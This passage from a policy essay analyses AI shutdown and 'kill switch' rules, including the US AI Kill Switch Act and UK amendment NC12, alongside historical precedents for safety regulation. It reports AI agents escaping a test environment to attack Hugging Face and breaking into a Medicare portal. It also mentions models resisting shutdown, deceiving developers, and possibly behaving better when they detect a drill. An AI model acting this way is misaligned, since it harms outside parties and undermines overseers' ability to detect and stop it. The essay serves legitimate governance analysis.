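Neither argument is quite strong enough. The draft defines red-teaming as the kind of structured testing that happens in a controlled environment, which implies that other structured testing may happen without one. The drafters could also have written a narrower exclusion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois exclude certain deceptive behaviour from incident reports only if it arises in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking,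 but not an attack on a real company. The federal draft has no such qualification, so a court would probably find that it excludes the breach.

Congress could fix this with a few words ending the exclusion for testing as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test. Some exclusion is necessary because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and the government should not order a shutdown when they succeed.

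The Medicare breach in June fits the draft somewhat better. That agent was not taking a hacking test, although the department would have to decide whether its assignment was part of some other structured test. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, so a report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before the company told Australia. But the report would have gone to Washington, and the draft does not require a company to tell the victim of an incident.

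An order from the department would have come too late in both cases. OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until it was over, and it would have had another 15 days to report it. By then the company had stopped the test and shut down the models. A government shutdown power is mainly useful when a company knows about a problem and refuses to act, or when several companies have to stop at once. The requirement to build controls matters more when an agent breaks into another company's computers unnoticed, but the controls help only if someone is monitoring the agent.

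### Shutting down data centres in Britain

By early June, before the export order and the disclosure of the summer's breaches, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed giving the British government the power to shut down AI. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, backed his proposal, amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill. The text is in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

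The amendment would let ministers make regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to order the shutdown of an AI system or the whole data centre that runs it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had helped to cause this, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

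This trigger is better designed than the American one because the minister would need evidence of an actual security failure but would not have to wait for a disaster. An AI system that pursued an unintended goal without endangering much would not meet it.

Sobel's amendment would also require data centre operators to have the equipment to carry out an order, a secure channel for receiving it, and regular emergency exercises to check that both worked. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before starting up again. Failing to comply would be a crime.

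The exercises are the most valuable part, because they would expose a broken control before anyone needed it. The secure channel addresses part of the objection about attackers, who might otherwise shut down a data centre with a forged order. It would also prevent a delay like the one after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI's warning went unread.

Acting on the building that houses the servers has an advantage over acting on the model, because cutting the power does not require a password. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the American bill, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Cutting the power also doesn't depend on whether the model is open or closed, or on who developed it.

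Shutting down a data centre could harm hospitals, banks and shops that keep their records there but have nothing to do with the emergency. The amendment does not require the minister to weigh that damage or to try shutting down the AI system first, and it should require both. The system might also be running in a data centre abroad, where British customers could still use it but a British order presumably could not reach it.

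The amendment also leaves out unreleased models. It applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that a company used only for its own research would not be covered, even if it broke into a hospital's computer systems.

| | US export order, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, posted draft | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
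| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A Secretary of State |
| What stops | Foreign access to two models; in practice, all customers' access | A model, one of its abilities, or some users' access | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| Trigger | No published standard | An incident that has already occurred | A security failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
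| Rehearsals | None required | None required | Regular exercises |
| Report to legislators | None set out in the letter | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |

The amendment offers only partial protection against political abuse. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. The amendment provides no similar appeal against the original order, although regulations could add one.

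The Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3. In September, the British government rejected the idea of a kill switch, although the Bank of England's governor called for one that month.

### Voluntary promises and state laws

Apart from export controls, the Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments, mainly the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

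Outside auditors could ask a company to stop a running agent and measure how long it takes, a test that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord, even after a bad audit, and an auditor cannot order it to fix anything. The accord would still be a useful trial of methods that a binding rule might later require.

Congress is also deciding whether federal rules should replace state ones. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years.

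The dispute is over whether states may set stricter rules than federal law. Developers reasonably object to filing different reports on different deadlines in fifty states. That objection is much weaker for a shutdown requirement, since a company that can stop a model for customers in California can do the same for customers in Ohio. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects does not obviously include shutdown controls, so a state might still revive that part of SB 1047.

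A federal ceiling, which would bar states from adding stricter rules, would be risky while the federal rules are untested. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law with its exclusion for structured testing, a ceiling would prevent states from covering escapes from tests, whereas a federal floor would let them. The Act would leave state AI laws in place, except that it would exempt companies' confidential submissions from state open-records laws.

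The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act may be moving in that direction. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that offer more protection and override weaker ones. By the end of November nobody had published the text. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, although he accepts that federal rules could override state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard.

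The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 30. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January 3, when new members take their seats and unfinished bills lapse. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will be in a better position as chair of the House Democrats, who will control the chamber.

He also plans to release a wider bill on testing and disclosure before the end of the year. On December 1 he argued that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, because specific requirements might soon need revising (Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That is a good reason to leave computing thresholds and stopping times to an agency, but not to leave the grounds for a shutdown vague, since the June order showed what happens when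 officials have to decide those during an emergency.

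## What brings rules forward and what holds them back

Four months after Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, it was still in committee. Earlier rules on control mechanisms took from months to decades. The SEC adopted its rule on runaway orders ten months after proposing it. The law requiring automatic train control came 38 years after the first official request to study the technology.

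| Rule | Failure foreseen | Control required | Requirement took force | Control worked in practice | Stage when the rule came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering guidelines (US) | 1973 | June 1976 | June 1976 | No major incident, perhaps because there was little danger | Argument |
| Backup for failed reactor shutdowns (US) | 1969 | June 1984 | In stages after July 1984 | Not yet needed by 2003 | Near misses |
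| Automatic train control (US) | By 1970 | October 2008 | Due 2015, extended to as late as 2020 | December 2020 | Major failures |
| Market access rule (US) | By January 2010 | November 2010 | July and November 2011 | Not at Knight in 2012 | Near misses |
| Kill switch for trading firms (EU) | By 2011 | 2014 | January 2018 | Slowly, at Citigroup in London in 2022 | Accidents abroad |
| Regulation AT (US) | By 2013 | Never (withdrawn 2020) | – | – | Proposed after a major failure |
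| AI Act, stop requirement (EU) | By 2021 | June 2024 | Due December 2027 or August 2028 | – | Argument |
| AI Act, duties for the most powerful models (EU) | By 2016 | June 2024 | August 2025 | Not yet shown | Argument and early experiments |
| SB 1047 shutdown duty (California) | By 2016 | Never (vetoed 2024) | – | – | Argument and early experiments |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | By 2016 | Proposed July 2026 | – | – | Near misses |

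The cases in the table can show that something sped up or delayed a rule at least once, but they can't show how often anticipatory rules succeed, because nobody drew them at random. A rule usually becomes well documented because something went wrong or because people fought over it. A random sample would include many uncontroversial rules that worked, as well as predicted disasters that never happened, with or without a rule. Prevented losses are also hard to detect, including any that the market access rule averted at other brokers.

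### Authority, cost and who can afford to wait

Someone had described the failure each rule in the table addressed before the rule was written, so a lack of foresight does not explain why some rules took so much longer than others. Legal authority explains a little of the difference. The SEC and NIH could act without a new law, and both acted quickly. The nuclear and railroad regulators also had authority, but one took fifteen years and the other declined to use it.

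A better explanation is how delay affects the people being regulated, who tend to help write a rule when waiting hurts them and to ask for another study when it benefits them. In 1974 the biologists had already stopped the disputed experiments, so every month without guidelines held up their own work. Nuclear plants, by contrast, kept running while the regulator studied failed shutdowns, and railroads saved billions of dollars by not installing train control.

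AI companies are mostly in the railroads' position, because they can keep training and selling models while legislators argue. OpenAI was briefly in the biologists' position in 2026, when it paused some of its training, and by September it was proposing binding rules for every developer. This fits the pattern, though a single company is weak evidence for it.

Cost also matters, especially when the people who pay are not the people who benefit. Train control was the most expensive control in the table relative to the deaths it would prevent, and it took the longest. But a cheap control can also fail if it is part of a contentious package. The kill switch in Regulation AT was much less controversial than the provision on source code, and Newsom did not mention SB 1047's shutdown duty in his veto message. In both cases, the stop requirement failed with the rest of the package.

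### How disasters open the way for laws

Disasters don't always produce rules. Regulation AT was proposed after Knight's failure and was never adopted. Political scientists can explain this fairly well. In a 1984 book, John Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A law becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. A disaster can open this window by pushing a problem up the agenda.

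The train-control law fits this account well. The safety board had recommended the policy for decades, the chlorine leak at Graniteville had drawn attention to the problem, and the Chatsworth collision changed the politics.

Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose idea of a "focusing event". According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland's definition covers a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect.

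There is reasonable evidence that disasters change what governments discuss. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed the leading issues in their field. Some also lead to laws. For example, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

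But attention often fails to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate the agenda but seldom lead to reform, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, whereas repeated experience does. The nuclear regulator likewise adopted its rule after incidents at both Browns Ferry and Salem. Government responses may also be cosmetic. *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes responses that range from disguised inaction to stricter standards.

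The breaches of 2026 fit Birkland's definition only partly. They revealed the possibility of worse harm, which is enough to meet its harm criterion, but the public learned of them later than the developers did. Australians heard about the Medicare breach six weeks after OpenAI's security team had documented it. AI failures may come to legislators' attention more as epidemics do. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, although it dominated the attention of Congress and the press, because it was not sudden and experts had expected it. Problems of that kind usually become visible through statistics that build up over time. If AI failures are similar, legislators will depend heavily on someone collecting those statistics.

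An opportunity to legislate can also arise without a disaster. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven major US financial laws from 1913 to 2020, finds that close elections and a bank merger, as well as crises, set off legislation. It also finds that ready-made proposals rarely survive unchanged. The EU's AI Act supports both points, since lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models to the original proposal largely in response to ChatGPT, a successful product.

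### Romano's case against laws made in a crisis

Even if disasters make regulation possible, the resulting laws may be bad. Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that this is the normal result in finance. After a crash, legislators who want to be re-elected must be seen to act when they know least about what went wrong. They turn to proposals already drafted for other purposes and leave the hard questions to agencies, which can take the blame later. The American system then makes a mistaken law very difficult to repeal.

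Romano's main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. Dodd-Frank was 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and required agencies to write 400 rules. A year later, they had missed 104 deadlines. Yet the Act did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that Romano considers central to the crisis.

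One of Romano's examples suggests that haste is only part of the problem. Central bankers spent about six years negotiating Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold, with little press attention and no crisis to hurry them. Romano believes these rules made the financial crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same risky assets. If so, experts who take their time can also misjudge a fast-changing industry, and rules written before a crisis need correcting as much as those written after one.

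As a remedy, Romano proposes that such laws expire after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep them. Each law would include criteria for judging its success. A panel of independent experts would then review the law, and Congress would vote on the panel's recommendation even if the responsible committees did nothing. In the 1970s, 35 American states adopted expiry laws for their agencies. The reviews led to some minor agencies being closed and others improved, but many states later gave up the reviews because they took too much time and money.

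Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, is more concerned that the industry will weaken crisis laws than that the laws will be flawed. Investors are scattered and poorly organised, so the financial industry normally gets its way, and only a crisis lets reformers overcome it. Once attention fades, enforcement weakens and the industry gradually gets the law weakened too. Coffee thinks agencies and legislators usually fix the flaws in crisis laws fairly soon anyway. An expiry date would give the industry another chance to remove the useful parts as well.

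Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are also well organised, and that a public review is harder to capture than an agency's technical rulemaking. Flaws were not always corrected quickly, either. It took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley.

The statistical evidence does not settle who is right. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, compared 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten came during a financial crisis or within two years of one, and these contained more regulation and were more complex than the other fifteen. Romano concedes that more regulation is not necessarily worse. The makeup of Congress may also partly explain the difference, because *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*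 finds that crisis laws tend to come from more liberal Congresses. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, found that crises are strongly linked to securities laws but much more weakly to banking laws.

The train-control law gives Romano some support. Congress did little analysis, used a proposal that was decades old and set a deadline that most railroads missed. But the old proposal would have prevented the crash. An expiry date five or six years after the 2008 law would have done harm. It would have fallen in 2013 or 2014, before the original installation deadline, so a railroad could have delayed buying equipment in the hope that the law would lapse.

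NIH revised its genetic engineering guidelines repeatedly as evidence came in and kept them in force in the meantime. Similarly, for a stop mechanism, a rule that continues by default but has a compulsory review date seems safer than one that expires automatically. The review should come sooner than Romano's five or six years, because AI companies replace their models every few months.

### When a control is worth its cost

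Much of the argument about acting early comes down to a short calculation. A control pays for itself when

yearly chance of the failure × loss × share of the loss prevented > yearly cost of the control.

Suppose a control costs $5 million a year and would halve the loss from a failure. If the failure would cost $100 million, the control would save $50 million, so it is worth its cost only if the chance of failure exceeds 10% a year. If the failure would cost $10 billion, the chance need only exceed 0.1% a year.

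When nobody knows how likely a failure is, regulators can ask how likely it would have to be for a rule's benefits to match its costs. They call this break-even analysis. The White House budget office recommends a version of it for rules with important benefits that can't be given a monetary value, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

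But comparing the cost of protection with the losses it would prevent settles a dispute only if everyone's estimate of the risk falls on the same side of the break-even point. In the reactor dispute, the regulator's staff expected a failed shutdown in 2% of years for a hundred reactors, while the industry's figures implied 0.09%. Suppose that each failure would have cost $10 billion, and that protecting all the reactors would have cost $5 million a year and prevented half the loss. (The real changes cost more.) On the staff's estimate, the protection would have been worth $100 million a year, twenty times its cost. On the industry's estimate, it would have been worth $4.5 million a year, slightly less than its cost. Correcting the error that the staff found in the industry's work would have doubled the industry's estimate to 0.18% and made the protection worth $9 million a year, more than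 its cost.

Because nobody can measure the risk, the outcome is likely to depend on who has to prove how large it is. For a new technology, a regulator that must show the risk is high enough will usually fail, and so will a company that must show it is low enough. Estimates of the risk of catastrophic AI failures probably differ by far more than the reactor estimates did.

One way to get past this disagreement is to start with controls cheap enough to be worthwhile on either side's estimate. If the control in this example cost $200,000 a year, it would break even at a probability of 0.004%, which is below both estimates. A stop mechanism for models that companies run on their own servers may well be that cheap.

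The share of the loss that a control prevents is also uncertain and easy to overestimate. Knight had a limit that prevented nothing because it was not connected to the orders. If the $5 million control works only one time in ten, it prevents 5% of the loss on average instead of 50%, and the break-even probability for a $10 billion failure rises from 0.1% to 1%. Testing whether the control works is therefore worth a good deal of money.

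By the same calculation, a company that would bear only a tenth of a $10 billion loss has a financial reason to buy the control only if the chance of failure is above 1%. Between 0.1% and 1%, the control is worth its cost to the public, but the company has no financial reason to install it. Even regulators who count everyone's losses may hesitate to require it, because the costs are immediate and the benefits come later, if at all. Romano quotes the International Monetary Fund's warning that this leads to "biases in favor of inaction".

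The same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the $5 million control breaks even at one chance in a million. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes a sensible standard: agencies should analyse unlikely catastrophes only when the analysis rests on credible scientific evidence rather than pure conjecture. An agent escaping from a test environment would easily meet that standard, but some human extinction scenarios might not.

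### Rules that need less foresight

A government can also choose rules that depend less on predicting a particular failure. A pre-set limit is the simplest, because it works whether the cause is a bug, a bad instruction or an attacker. But somebody has to keep the limit up to date, which Citigroup did not do, and it applies only to the kind of action it measures. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal mostly read files, so a cap on deletions would not have stopped it.

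Timed stop drills, in which an inspector orders a company to stop a running agent, test whether a control works before anyone needs it. The best evidence for such drills comes from the Kahl reactor in Germany, where a routine test exposed stuck relays. The relays had passed a test about two weeks earlier, so one successful drill is weak evidence that a control will still work a month later.

Drills also don't test the hardest part, which is detecting the problem. Staff who receive an inspector's order already know there is something to stop, whereas OpenAI took eight days to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An inspector could test monitoring too by planting a harmless imitation of a runaway agent without warning the staff who watch for one. Even then, a model that detected the drill might behave better than it would in a real emergency.

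Mandatory near-miss reports would help regulators find failures they had not thought of. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how other fields define near misses without requiring anyone to judge how close they came to disaster. US rules on genetic research count any escape of an organism from containment, even a small spill that threatened nobody's health. An equivalent AI rule could cover any agent that leaves its test environment or uses a password it was not given. This definition would be much clearer than the AI Kill Switch Act's phrase about unintended goals, and it would include break-ins that harm-based definitions may miss.

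The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Companies will report little if each report can be used against them. Aviation has dealt with this partly by having NASA collect confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and some US reporting systems offer limited immunity from penalties, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that AI rules also separate reporting from liability and give investigations to an independent body. But immunity may protect a careless company, so it should probably cover prompt reports and not the harm itself.

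A company also can't report what it has not noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. A reporting system should therefore accept reports from customers and victims. Reports achieve nothing unless somebody can act on them. For decades, the railroad investigators had excellent records of preventable crashes but no power to order a remedy.

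The last design postpones a duty until AI systems reach a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays deployment if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would first have to secure the model's weights against theft. The appeal is as much political as technical, because people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Transformer, an AI news publication, pointed out that the researchers who called in 2024 for a high standard of evidence wanted something similar, a plan that matches possible developments to policy responses.

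By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced they would have one by early 2025. California then required large developers to publish and follow a framework. The legal requirement is progress from a voluntary promise, but each company still writes its own thresholds and largely decides when it has reached them.

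Since then, recognising a danger has proved easier than responding to it adequately. OpenAI was already assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk seven months before its test environment failed to contain them.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that commitments written in 2020 might well have included a promise to pause development if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. This does not show that any company broke its word, because nobody made that promise, but it does suggest that people may dispute a warning sign when it appears, even if they had expected it to be decisive. The essay also admits that nobody knows which protections would be appropriate, so the commitment could not specify what developers should do once the warning sign appeared.

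Capability is an awkward trigger for a rule because testers have to infer it, whereas access is easier to check. A duty to have a working stop mechanism could begin when a developer gives an agent an internet connection or the power to change other people's systems, regardless of the agent's estimated capability. That rule would still not cover an agent that obtained access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026.
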